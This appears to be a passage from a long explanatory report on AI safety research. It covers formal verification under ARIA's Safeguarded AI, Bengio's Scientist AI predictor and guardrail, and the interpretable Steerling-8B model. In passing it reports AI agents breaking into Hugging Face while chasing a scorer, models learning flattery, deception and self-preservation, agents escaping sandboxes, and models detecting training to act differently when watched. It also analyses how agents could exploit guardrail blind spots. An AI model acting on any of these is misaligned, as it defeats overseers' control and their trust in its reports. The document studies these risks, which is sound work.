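Sorting is a familiar task, and its complete specification fits in a sentence. The specification for a web browser would fill a book, and a gap in it might not produce anything as obviously wrong as 3, 3, 3. Ammann wants tools that help people audit specifications by looking for hidden assumptions and strange cases. A tool that displayed a few of the outputs allowed by the programmer's first specification would have exposed the mistake immediately. For a large system, though, an AI would have to choose which cases to display, so the programmer would again be relying on its judgement.

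ARIA would like to extend this division of labour to neural networks that control machines. Suppose a controller halves an error x, perhaps a deviation in voltage, at every step. To prove that the error dies away, nobody needs to follow it from every possible starting point. Define V(x) = x². After one step the value is

V(x/2) = x²/4

which is smaller than x² unless the error is already zero. Because V shrinks to a quarter of its value each time, the error must approach zero from any start. A quantity that proves stability in this way is a Lyapunov function. For a complicated neural controller, a person may have no hope of finding one, but an AI can train another network to act as one. The checker then has to confirm that its value falls throughout the region where the controller will operate. Confirming this is much easier than finding the function.

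To write proofs about such different things, researchers need a common mathematical language. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects to develop one, seven of which have closed, according to its list of teams, *Safeguarded AI*. The projects are meant to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. Two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system. The paper is useful groundwork but far from a tool that a grid operator could use. Under the 2025 timetable, working software would arrive in August or September 2027, only a few months before the programme ends.

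### seL4 and the helicopter

ARIA can cite seL4 as a real system that a proof made much safer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of the memory. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its C code does what its specification requires in every case. The proof rules out many of the bugs that attackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that seL4 can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C correctly, and that several hundred lines of lower-level code contained no mistakes.

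The work was slow. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, puts it at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. The actual figure would probably be higher, since ARIA notes that the effort has tended to scale badly with system size.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the approach in vehicles through a programme called HACMS, led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and later of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They wrote proofs only for the most critical software and used seL4 to keep it separate from ordinary programs.

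DARPA also hired a red team, a group of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Before the rebuild, the team could easily take over the aircraft's computers. In a later test of Little Bird, they started with access to one part of its computer system, as if they had already broken in. They had six weeks to get from there to the systems that fly the helicopter, and they failed.

A failed attack is weak evidence of security when nobody knows why it failed, because a later attacker may be better. In this case, the proofs explain much of why the attack failed. If seL4 meets its specification, a program in one compartment cannot write to another compartment's memory, however skilled the program's author is. In Kletz's terms, the engineers removed a hazard from the microkernel, then used the microkernel to contain hazards in the rest of the software.

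### Getting a program out of a network

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to use proofs for much more than helicopters. Their paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023) is about controlling AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It proposes that programs carry proofs that they meet human requirements, and that hardware run only programs that have such proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a proof is the one barrier that an AI far cleverer than any person could not get around, because even that AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

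This is true of the theorem, but an AI could still find a false assumption in the model of the machine. To justify the word "only", they would also have to show that every other approach must fail, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that about methods not yet invented.

Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped to deal with unreadable weights by converting what a network has learned into ordinary code and then discarding the network. Tegmark's toy example with addition was a conversion of this kind.

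His group tested the idea on a range of small tasks with a method called MIPS, which Eric Michaud and colleagues describe in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time and keep a few numbers as a memory of what they have read. For example, a network that adds binary numbers must remember whether to carry a one. It may store this as 0.83 or −2.1, but only two cases matter, carry or no carry. MIPS looks for such patterns and replaces the memories with whole numbers. It then builds a table that gives the next memory and the output for each combination of memory and input. Finally, it searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes it as a Python program.

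The researchers tested MIPS on 62 tasks that such networks can learn, and it produced a correct program for 32. When they asked GPT-4 to write the programs directly, it solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 could not, so the two together solved 43.

That was a respectable result for a method that used no human code. But MIPS failed on 30 tasks that were simple enough for a tiny network, and a large language model has billions of weights. Later models also write code far better than GPT-4. It has become easier to get a verified program by asking a language model to write one than by extracting it from a network. Tegmark later worked on measuring how well models write verified programs.

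However, the easier method gives up part of the original aim. Extraction would have replaced the network with something readable, but a language model that writes a verified program remains unreadable itself.

### AI that writes proofs

One reason to expect rapid progress is that proofs suit reinforcement learning unusually well, since a computer can check with certainty whether each attempt succeeded. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way, as Thomas Hubert and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2025). They used a language model to turn ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million statements in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the statements, and training reinforced the choices that led to valid proofs.

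AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, which brought the combined score to silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants had nine hours for all six.

Olympiad problems are stated exactly, but most software has no exact statement of what it should do. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues, is a closer test of what ARIA wants. "Vericoding" means writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. The researchers gave ordinary language models 12,504 specifications in three languages.

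| Proof language | Specifications | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The models did best in Dafny partly because an automatic solver does much of the reasoning, while in Lean whoever writes the proof usually has to supply more of it. The three sets also contain different problems, so the gap between 82 and 27 percent does not measure the languages alone. On an older task, in which the program already exists and the model adds only what Dafny needs for the proof, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. All these figures come from models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

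The benchmark supplies the specification, so it doesn't test whether a model can write one, which may be the hardest part of the job. A model could score highly without being able to tell a good specification from one that allows 3, 3, 3.

Google DeepMind has since spent four weeks applying a newer system, AlphaProof Code, to parts of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report from Ars Technica, the researchers proved several security properties and found no new weaknesses. They also ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws. It found the flaws, which made a proof impossible.

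The test on old versions is valuable because it checks the specification as well as the code. A specification that was too loose would have let the flawed versions pass. This one caught their flaws, but it might still miss a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

Signal was a favourable case. The researchers covered only parts of the protocol and left out the rest of the app. Signal's own developers had already done some formal verification, and people guided and reviewed the work at key stages. Google has not disclosed the cost. Even so, the work took only four weeks on widely used security software, a much faster pace than seL4's, which makes ARIA's bet on tools look reasonable.

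### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first use of those tools because AI has made attacks easier. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 weaknesses in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them highly serious. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. ARIA argues that defenders are at a disadvantage mainly because of how people write software. Defenders who patch bugs one at a time have to find them all, while an attacker needs only a few that work together. With a proof, defenders can eliminate a whole class of bugs at once.

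In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for projects that would test this idea. "Blue Teams" would each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security software and prove that it works. The projects run in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team builds and verifies software for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. The attackers can watch the work from the beginning, so they do not have to spend their week learning how the system operates.

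One suggested target is the software that manages a private network built with WireGuard, a tool for encrypted connections. When an employee leaves a company or loses a laptop, this software has to cut the device off. The proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach the machines that the company's rules allow, even as devices join, change their keys and leave. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issued the identities did so correctly, so it would not rule out an attacker tricking the company into approving a stolen laptop.

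ARIA acknowledges these limits. It warns applicants that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may omit a real one, and that assumptions may prove false once the software is in use, so it funds a red team as well as proofs. It also estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on methods like deceiving people or tampering with suppliers. Perfect software would therefore prevent less than half of the damage, unless attackers gave up when their preferred methods stopped working.

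ARIA had planned to fund three to six Blue Teams and one red team. It is now funding eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and its call for more Blue Teams is still open. The work is due to finish by the end of November 2027. The most informative result will be what the red team breaks, and whether it gets in through an error in the proved code or through something the proof didn't cover.

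### Safer software from an unchanged AI

If the projects succeed, criminals, governments and AI agents will all have fewer bugs to exploit. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 might have found verified software much harder to get through, but it would not have changed their focus on the automatic scorer. The proofs cover the program, not the AI that wrote it. That AI still has unreadable weights and whatever goals it picked up in training, so it could write a flawless firewall and still help with a fraud.

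Verified software could also help to contain an AI. Developers run agents inside a sandbox, a closed part of a computer that the agents are not supposed to escape, and verifying the sandbox's software could eliminate many of the bugs that let them out. But an agent is rarely useful unless it is allowed to send messages, run code or spend money, and it could use those permissions to do harm even if the sandbox had no bugs.

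The AI can also go wrong while helping with the verification. A dishonest model cannot get a false proof past a sound checker, but it might suggest a specification with a convenient gap, or hide something in a part of the program that has no specification. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. One of the programme's open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, an assumption the gatekeeper was supposed to make less important.

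ARIA has moved to the problems where Guaranteed Safe AI, the framework behind the original plan, had the best chance of working. Software runs on machines that people designed, so its world model is much easier to write than a model of a hospital or a national grid. The move is sensible and fits the critics' view that proofs work best in closed, well-understood systems, but it postpones testing whether they are right about other systems. ARIA still lists energy, transport and medical devices among its later targets, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

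## Scientist AI, a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio wants to train AI so that it never acquires goals of its own, whereas ARIA's verified software does not address the goals of the AI that writes it. Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, estimates how probable statements are and has no preference about which come true. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build this kind of AI with philanthropic money.

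Bengio takes the laws of physics as the model for Scientist AI. A good flood simulation predicts which houses will be under water, without adjusting the forecast to protect any of them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neural network could make similarly impartial predictions about anything people can put into words, including what other agents will do. The paper gives a design and a mathematical argument for its safety, but no experiments.

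### Where the unwanted goals come from

Bengio and colleagues trace implicit agency to both main stages of standard training. Much of the text used in pretraining comes from people who want something. A character who is about to lose his job may plead, bargain or lie, and a network must reproduce this behavior to predict his next line well. The researchers think networks can pick up human drives such as self-preservation this way, without anyone intending it.

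Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds a different pressure, because it rewards an answer for its effect on the rater. People like hearing that they are right. If flattering answers get better scores than corrections, training makes flattery more common. With a more capable model, the same pressure could favour deception that raters don't notice.

A system with a goal may adopt other goals that help it reach the first. Staying switched on and controlling more resources help with almost any goal, so many researchers expect capable agents to seek both.

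Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses the incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents are consistent with his diagnosis but don't prove it. Flattery by models is fairly direct evidence that rewarding approval has side effects. His claim about imitation is harder to test, because a model that writes like a frightened person may have copied only the style.

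### Recording who said what

Ordinary pretraining treats a theorem, an advertisement and a lie alike, as text to continue. To avoid training a model to imitate its sources, LawZero would first turn each source in the training data into statements that are certainly true. If the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the training data would include the statement that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false. Text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", can also be turned into a true statement by naming who said it, as in "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'"

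Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation. They use the plain form, "X is true", only for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. They record nearly everything else as a "communication act", with its author, place of publication and date. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) puts even the claims in scientific papers in that category.

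The labels give the network something to explain. Suppose a drug has a 10 percent chance of working before anyone comments on it. The manufacturer would announce that it works with probability 95 percent if it does, and with probability 60 percent if it doesn't. After the announcement, the chance that the drug works is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percent. An independent laboratory would make the same announcement with probability 80 percent if the drug works and only 5 percent if it doesn't, so its word alone would raise the chance from 10 to 64 percent. An imitator only has to reproduce the sentence in each case. A network that explains the announcements has to consider why each speaker made them, and one possible reason is that the drug works.

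People would then ask the finished system about the statement "the drug works" rather than "an expert said that the drug works", because asking about the second would only get a prediction of what experts say.

LawZero has not published a complete algorithm for labelling text in this way, though the 2026 paper lists requirements for the labelling program. Labelling a false claim as a measurement would be an especially serious mistake, because the system would then treat the claim as certain. Labelling doubtful cases as communication acts reduces this risk. It also offers some protection against people who plant falsehoods online, since a planted falsehood enters the data only as something that somebody wrote. An attack on the labelling program itself could still succeed.

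### From records to probabilities

The main component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability. Training pushes this number toward the Bayesian posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

where Q is the Predictor, D is the whole labelled dataset and P starts from a broad prior over possible causal models of the world, with shorter models favoured. There are far too many possible statements for anyone to calculate the posterior exactly, so the network can only approximate it.

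The paper uses "honest" in a narrow sense. An honest prediction can still be wrong, but it depends on the prior, the data and the kind of model, not on the prediction's effects.

A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes. When somebody has written X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes, and it might add "the writer is selling something". The Predictor then estimates the probability of each. This trains the Predictor on plain factual statements even in subjects such as politics, where nearly all the data are things people have said.

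The Explainer also helps to answer questions. Asked whether a ferry will sail tomorrow, it might propose a possible cause, such as "the storm reaches the coast tonight". Suppose the Predictor gives the storm a probability of 30 percent, and gives the ferry a 10 percent chance of sailing if the storm comes and 90 percent if it doesn't. The probability that the ferry sails is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. For a harder question, the system would average over several sampled sets of causes. It could also show the causes to the user, who would see that the forecast depends on a storm.

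The Explainer avoids most of Varshney and Alemzadeh's objection to after-the-fact explanations, because its statements are used to calculate the answer. But each probability in the calculation still comes from a network whose weights nobody can interpret.

The problem of getting a model to report what it knows, rather than what a person would say, is called eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio claims only a partial solution, which is to treat probabilities close to 1 as "true", those close to 0 as "false" and the rest as "unknown". He argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system's confident answers, though it might answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out.

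Questions about future harm rarely have certain answers, so Bengio asks about the probability of harm instead. The question "Is the probability of harm between 0.90 and 0.95, given the data?" has a definite yes-or-no answer, even though the harm itself remains uncertain.

The paper defines "confident" precisely. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95 percent when the posterior is below 90 percent, or below 5 percent when the posterior is above 10 percent. The paper proves that such failures become rare as training continues, but it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, and most of the result follows from that assumption. It is unknown how close a real network would get to the posterior with a realistic amount of computing.

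When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he said that the meaning of the hidden statements might drift. Inside the system, "the drug is harmless" could gradually come to mean something slightly different, such as "nobody has complained about the drug". He has arguments against this happening but could not rule it out completely, and he suggested checking whether the system uses words the way an ordinary language model does.

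### A guardrail that measures added harm

The Predictor takes no actions. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides when to consult it, which tools to use and what to release. Any goals belong in this program, where people can read and audit them.

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold asks the Predictor for the probability of a named harm in two cases: if it gives the answer and if it abstains. It then compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the probability of harm is 1 percent after answering and 0.1 percent after abstaining. The excess is

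ln(0.01 / 0.99) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −4.6 + 6.9 = 2.3

If the designers have set the threshold at 1, the Scaffold withholds the answer.

Measuring added risk in log-odds makes the guardrail stricter about rare harms than likely ones. If the harm has a 10 percent chance of happening anyway, an answer that doubles it to 20 percent adds only 0.8 to the log-odds, so the Scaffold releases it. Yet that answer adds ten percentage points of risk, while the one it withheld would have added less than one. Designers could avoid this by also limiting the increase in percentage points.

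Small increases can also add up. Five answers that each add 0.9 would all pass, but if the increases accumulate, they raise the risk from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on each answer does not ensure safety over a whole deployment, which developers would have to check separately. The researchers also assume that abstaining is the cautious choice, but it may not be when a doctor is asking about an overdose.

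Designers can describe the harm in ordinary language, which is much easier than writing the mathematical specification that Guaranteed Safe AI needs. The Predictor can account for several readings of a phrase such as "serious injury". However, it provides only an estimate of the action's risk, not a proof.

Some forecasts also change the outcome they predict. Suppose depositors stay calm if the published risk of a bank run is below 20 percent, and the true risk is then 5 percent. If the published figure is higher, they panic, and the true risk rises to 90 percent. Forecasts of 5 and 90 percent would therefore both be accurate once published. A Predictor with a stake in the bank could select the one that served its interests. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the Scaffold, which must follow written, audited rules and may select the less harmful forecast.

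### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence invariance is the rule that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as central to the safety case. The Predictor may learn that a forecast of 90 percent would cause a bank run, but training must not favour a version of the network because its forecasts cause or prevent bank runs.

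Ordinary engineering could easily break this rule. Suppose engineers release ten versions of a forecaster for a month and keep the most accurate one. A version whose forecasts caused the events they described would have an advantage, even if nobody wanted it to influence anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid developers from choosing between versions by their results after release. Developers can still include those results as ordinary records in the dataset for a later round of training.

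Bengio would also rule out training a network to minimize its anticipated future errors. Such a network might produce biased forecasts that persuade its engineers to give it more computing power.

A company may find the rule hard to follow. If managers abandon versions that customers dislike, they are selecting for the effect on customers, even if the training program never uses customers' opinions.

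The authors also define the property mathematically. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every σ, where σ is a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past alone and that the prior cannot tell apart. In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Up and down are mirror images, so the probability that the Predictor gives to a rise from 3 must equal the probability it gives to a fall from −3. A Predictor that steered the number toward 5 would break this rule, because it would have to push upward from both places.

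A Predictor that steered the number toward 0 would not violate the definition, since 0 is its own mirror image. The definition therefore excludes some kinds of steering and permits others. How much it excludes in the real world depends on how many such symmetries there are, which the paper does not analyse. The paper proves that the posterior has the property, but a half-trained network is not expected to have it, because it makes lopsided errors. The paper requires only that the training process treat mirror-image networks alike.

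### The safety bound

Even if the posterior is harmless, training might produce a dangerous network on the way to it. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that pass the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering.

Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into groups with nearly the same training loss, so that those in a group are about equally far from the posterior overall. The theorem states that

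P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the limit is 1, so it gives no assurance.

The proof is short. The overall chance cannot exceed C × R because it is a weighted average of the chances in the groups, none of which exceeds C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

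They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. Bengio compares this to the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the paper's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the Predictor to pass 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

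### Could training line up the errors?

That number is so small because the calculation, which the paper presents as an illustration, assumes that errors are independent. The paper's theorem does not make this assumption. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so a single bad rule, such as "a calm and polite reply is harmless", could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million within some group follows that rule, R is at least one in a million, however many errors the harm requires.

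Training could also make the blind spot more common without ever rewarding harm. Most calm and polite replies are harmless, so a network might learn to treat them all as harmless. The Explainer could make things worse if it never proposed "the chatbot is turning this user against her friends", because the system would then miss that danger in every conversation.

Bengio and colleagues have several replies. They require training to give a minimum weight to the questions about harm that the guardrail will ask, so a rule that often fails on them would raise the loss. They also argue that consequence invariance removes any direct push toward harm and leaves only accidental correlations. A more detailed version of the bound, for a single group, shows how large those would have to be:

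P(dangerous | group) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how well the information used in training, such as the gradients that guide each weight update, happens to pick out dangerous Predictors. K₀ allows for bias in the starting networks, and N is the number of error patterns that would permit the harm. The last term, dΨ, measures how rare the dangerous pattern is. Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, which is astronomically large, and Ψ measures how much each question contributes to that rarity. K and ln N are expected to depend on the much smaller number of errors that the harm requires. If so, dΨ is far larger than the other terms, and the probability is negligible.

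A shared blind spot undermines this argument because it can make Ψ tiny. According to the paper, the advantage of a large d can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where the network can change a lot with little effect on its loss. A blind spot about an unusual form of manipulation could be such a case, because it would affect few training questions and so barely raise the average loss.

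This is the weakest step in the safety case. The paper gives reasons to doubt that training would line up harmful errors by accident, but it does not rule this out. A simpler result in the appendix does not depend on this step. It states that a Predictor becomes safe as it approaches the posterior, provided that the posterior's own guarded answers are safe, but no real training run reaches that limit.

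A blind spot in the Predictor isn't a goal and may do little damage by itself, but it becomes more dangerous when the Predictor guards another AI. An agent with harmful aims could search for actions that the guardrail wrongly allows. That search would supply the coordination that the safety argument expects to be rare. The theorem doesn't cover questions that an adversary has designed to fool the Predictor. Bengio agrees that developers would have to design the agents not to exploit the guardrail. Yet LawZero promotes the system as an ideal guardrail for frontier models, a use in which such attacks are likely.

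The paper suggests testing parts of the argument by training Predictors from many random starting points and attacking them to find dangerous ones with similar losses. If the attackers found many, R could not be small. If they found none, R might still be too large, because the dangerous networks could be rare but not rare enough. Researchers could also check whether gradients or other information from training predicts which networks make dangerous errors. A strong connection would suggest that C is large.

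### Harm that the theorem does not count

Under the theorem, whether a Predictor is dangerous depends on the posterior, not on what is actually true. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, the posterior gives poisoning a low probability, and so does an honest Predictor. People may die, but the Predictor still doesn't qualify as dangerous under the theorem. The grid controller's certificate failed in the heatwave for a similar reason.

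The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. For example, accurate predictions would be useful to a terrorist. The guardrail might block such requests, but whoever runs the Scaffold can change the threshold or remove the guardrail. The safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, and of several Predictors that interact, is left to future work. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that nobody has designed the prior or the dataset to steer the posterior toward harm.

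### Goals that come back

Dung and Mai compared seven approaches to making AI safe and judged that Scientist AI was among those with the fewest ways to fail. A system without goals has no reason to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. But Dung and Mai doubt that developers can keep goals out of such a system. Agency might emerge naturally, "perhaps even almost inevitably", in a sufficiently capable system. For example, a network might learn to plan its reasoning in order to answer hard questions, and might then use that skill for something else.

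Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either reveal its plans in the Explainer's statements, where people could find them, or have to give a coordinated series of false harm estimates, which the safety bound makes unlikely. They concede that a network may hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which the Explainer would not reveal. In that case, the reply depends on the bound, which assumes that training does not produce coordinated errors.

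Users could also supply the goal that the Predictor lacks. Someone could repeatedly ask which step would most increase a company's power, take that step and report the result. The user and the Predictor would then together act as an agent pursuing that goal. An honest answer to "How can we cure cancer?" might even be to build an AI agent and have it work on the problem.

The paper accepts that a system containing the Predictor can be an agent, but argues that its goals would then be in code that people can read rather than in billions of weights. This would help an operator who wants to know what the system is doing, but it wouldn't stop one with bad intentions. LawZero is also working on agents that use the Predictor.

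Another objection is that Scientist AI does not run experiments, which may limit what it can learn about cause and effect. For example, people who take vitamins may be healthier because vitamins work, or because people who look after their health buy vitamins. More observational data may never show which explanation is right, whereas a trial could. Scientist AI could learn from trials that other people have run, and the Scaffold could look things up or run simulations. The results of new experiments could also be added to a later dataset. But this would probably be slower than reinforcement learning, in which agents act and get immediate feedback.

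### The price in capability

Dung and Mai see limited capability as the main weakness of Scientist AI. They expect systems of this kind to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give developers a strong reason to use ordinary models even if Scientist AI were safe.

LawZero claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is reasonable within the design, because a Predictor closer to the posterior should forecast better and miss fewer harms. But the claim is not a comparison between Scientist AI and an ordinary model trained with the same amount of data and compute.

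Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough Predictor could recover everything a language model needs to predict the next word, because labelling adds information to the text and removes none. In principle, it could use the same architecture, data and computing power as the language model. They have not tested this, and the Explainer would add computation to each answer. If it sampled 20 sets of ten statements, the Predictor would have to make at least 200 extra estimates for one question.

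Capability is especially important for a guardrail, because one weaker than the agent it monitors might catch obvious dangers but could miss a plan that only the agent understands. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as wanting the guardrail to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. He planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of frontier models.

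### What LawZero has tested

The published case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. LawZero's 2026 paper reports no trained Predictor, no working program for labelling text and no measurement of C or R. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA. It called the resources essential for training and evaluating core components at scale, which suggests that much of this work had yet to be done.

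LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment on existing language models. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text. They either set some of the numbers that pass between its layers to zero, as in the training technique dropout, or added random noise to them. Then they asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. They tested models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families with 8 billion to 32 billion weights, and all of them could easily identify the sentence, often without a mistake.

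After seeing labelled examples, the models could also learn to tell dropout from noise. One model, Qwen3-32B, had some ability to do this without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger. Swapping the labels in the examples lowered its accuracy, which suggests that it already associated each effect with the right name.

Developers have used dropout during training, so a model that can detect dropout might be able to detect when it is being trained, whatever the input text. A model with hidden goals could then behave well in training and differently afterward. The experiment supports Bengio's worry about ordinary models, but it provides no evidence that Scientist AI would avoid the problem.

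Some tests of the design would not need a frontier-scale system. Researchers could check whether a small Predictor gives different probabilities to "the bridge is safe" and "an engineer said that the bridge is safe", and whether its answers stay the same when they translate the question. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an ordinary language model on labelled data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. They do not want the real Predictor to start from such a model, because their guarantees depend on training it on labelled data alone. Success in the experiment would be encouraging, but it could not show how capable a Predictor trained only on labelled data would become, because the language model would already have learned by imitating people.

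## Steerling-8B, a language model that answers through named concepts

Scientist AI would give its reasons in words, but people still could not read the network that weighs them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks nobody should rely on an unreadable model for decisions such as bail or parole. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain the first. The second model must sometimes misrepresent the first, because if the two always matched, people could use the second and discard the first. If they match in nine cases out of ten, a prisoner applying for parole cannot tell whether the explanation is right in his case.

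Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. She and her colleagues found a short list of rules that is about as accurate. The rules predict a new arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. A judge can read these rules in a few seconds and object to them, for instance because they treat young men differently from young women.

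Rudin disputes many researchers' assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, especially for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. Text is harder because no short list of rules predicts the next word of an arbitrary sentence.

Koh and colleagues offered a compromise for complicated inputs in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their networks grades arthritis from knee X-rays. It first estimates features that doctors have named, such as bone spurs, and a simpler final step computes the grade from those estimates alone. If a doctor sees that the network has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur, she can correct the estimate and get a new grade. The part that estimates the features from the X-ray is still an ordinary network that nobody can interpret.

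A model for knees needs only a few concepts, but a language model needs concepts for anything people write about. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights built on this plan. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace every word it produces to the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who built the model, describe its design and tests in detail in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The results below are therefore the company's own, but Guide Labs has published the weights, so outsiders can check the results.

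### Labelling a trillion tokens

The team first built a system called Atlas to produce a list of concepts and a training text with those concepts marked. Atlas split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers and computer code, into 44 million chunks. Most chunks were about 150 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Mistral-Small, an openly available language model, then attached short tags to each chunk. For a passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game, the tags included "gaming", "streaks" and "how-to".

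This produced about 14 million different tags, many of which meant nearly the same thing. A program grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and discarded incoherent groups. Mistral then named each group and wrote a one-sentence description of it. The team then merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, about 80 describe tone, and only 8 are relevant to AI alignment.

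Finally, the team trained a much smaller model to apply the labels and ran it over 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Steerling therefore learns from a small model's imitation of a larger model's judgement. Mistral also rated the labels' relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the connection is weak or tangential and 3 means the concept is moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the small model's labels for new text averaged 2.94.

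A language model can give a confident name to a meaningless group of words, so the team also ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, the team listed the words that were unusually common in text with that label. Nine people who saw only these lists tried to name the concepts and rated how well the words fit together. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses, a borderline case in 27 percent, and mostly noise in 17 percent.

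In the next round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library-style classification | 2.08 |

Atlas is evidently good at naming lists of words, but the participants judged words taken from the training text, before Steerling was involved. A label can describe its list perfectly even if the number the model computes under that label represents something slightly different.

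### From a sentence to a sum

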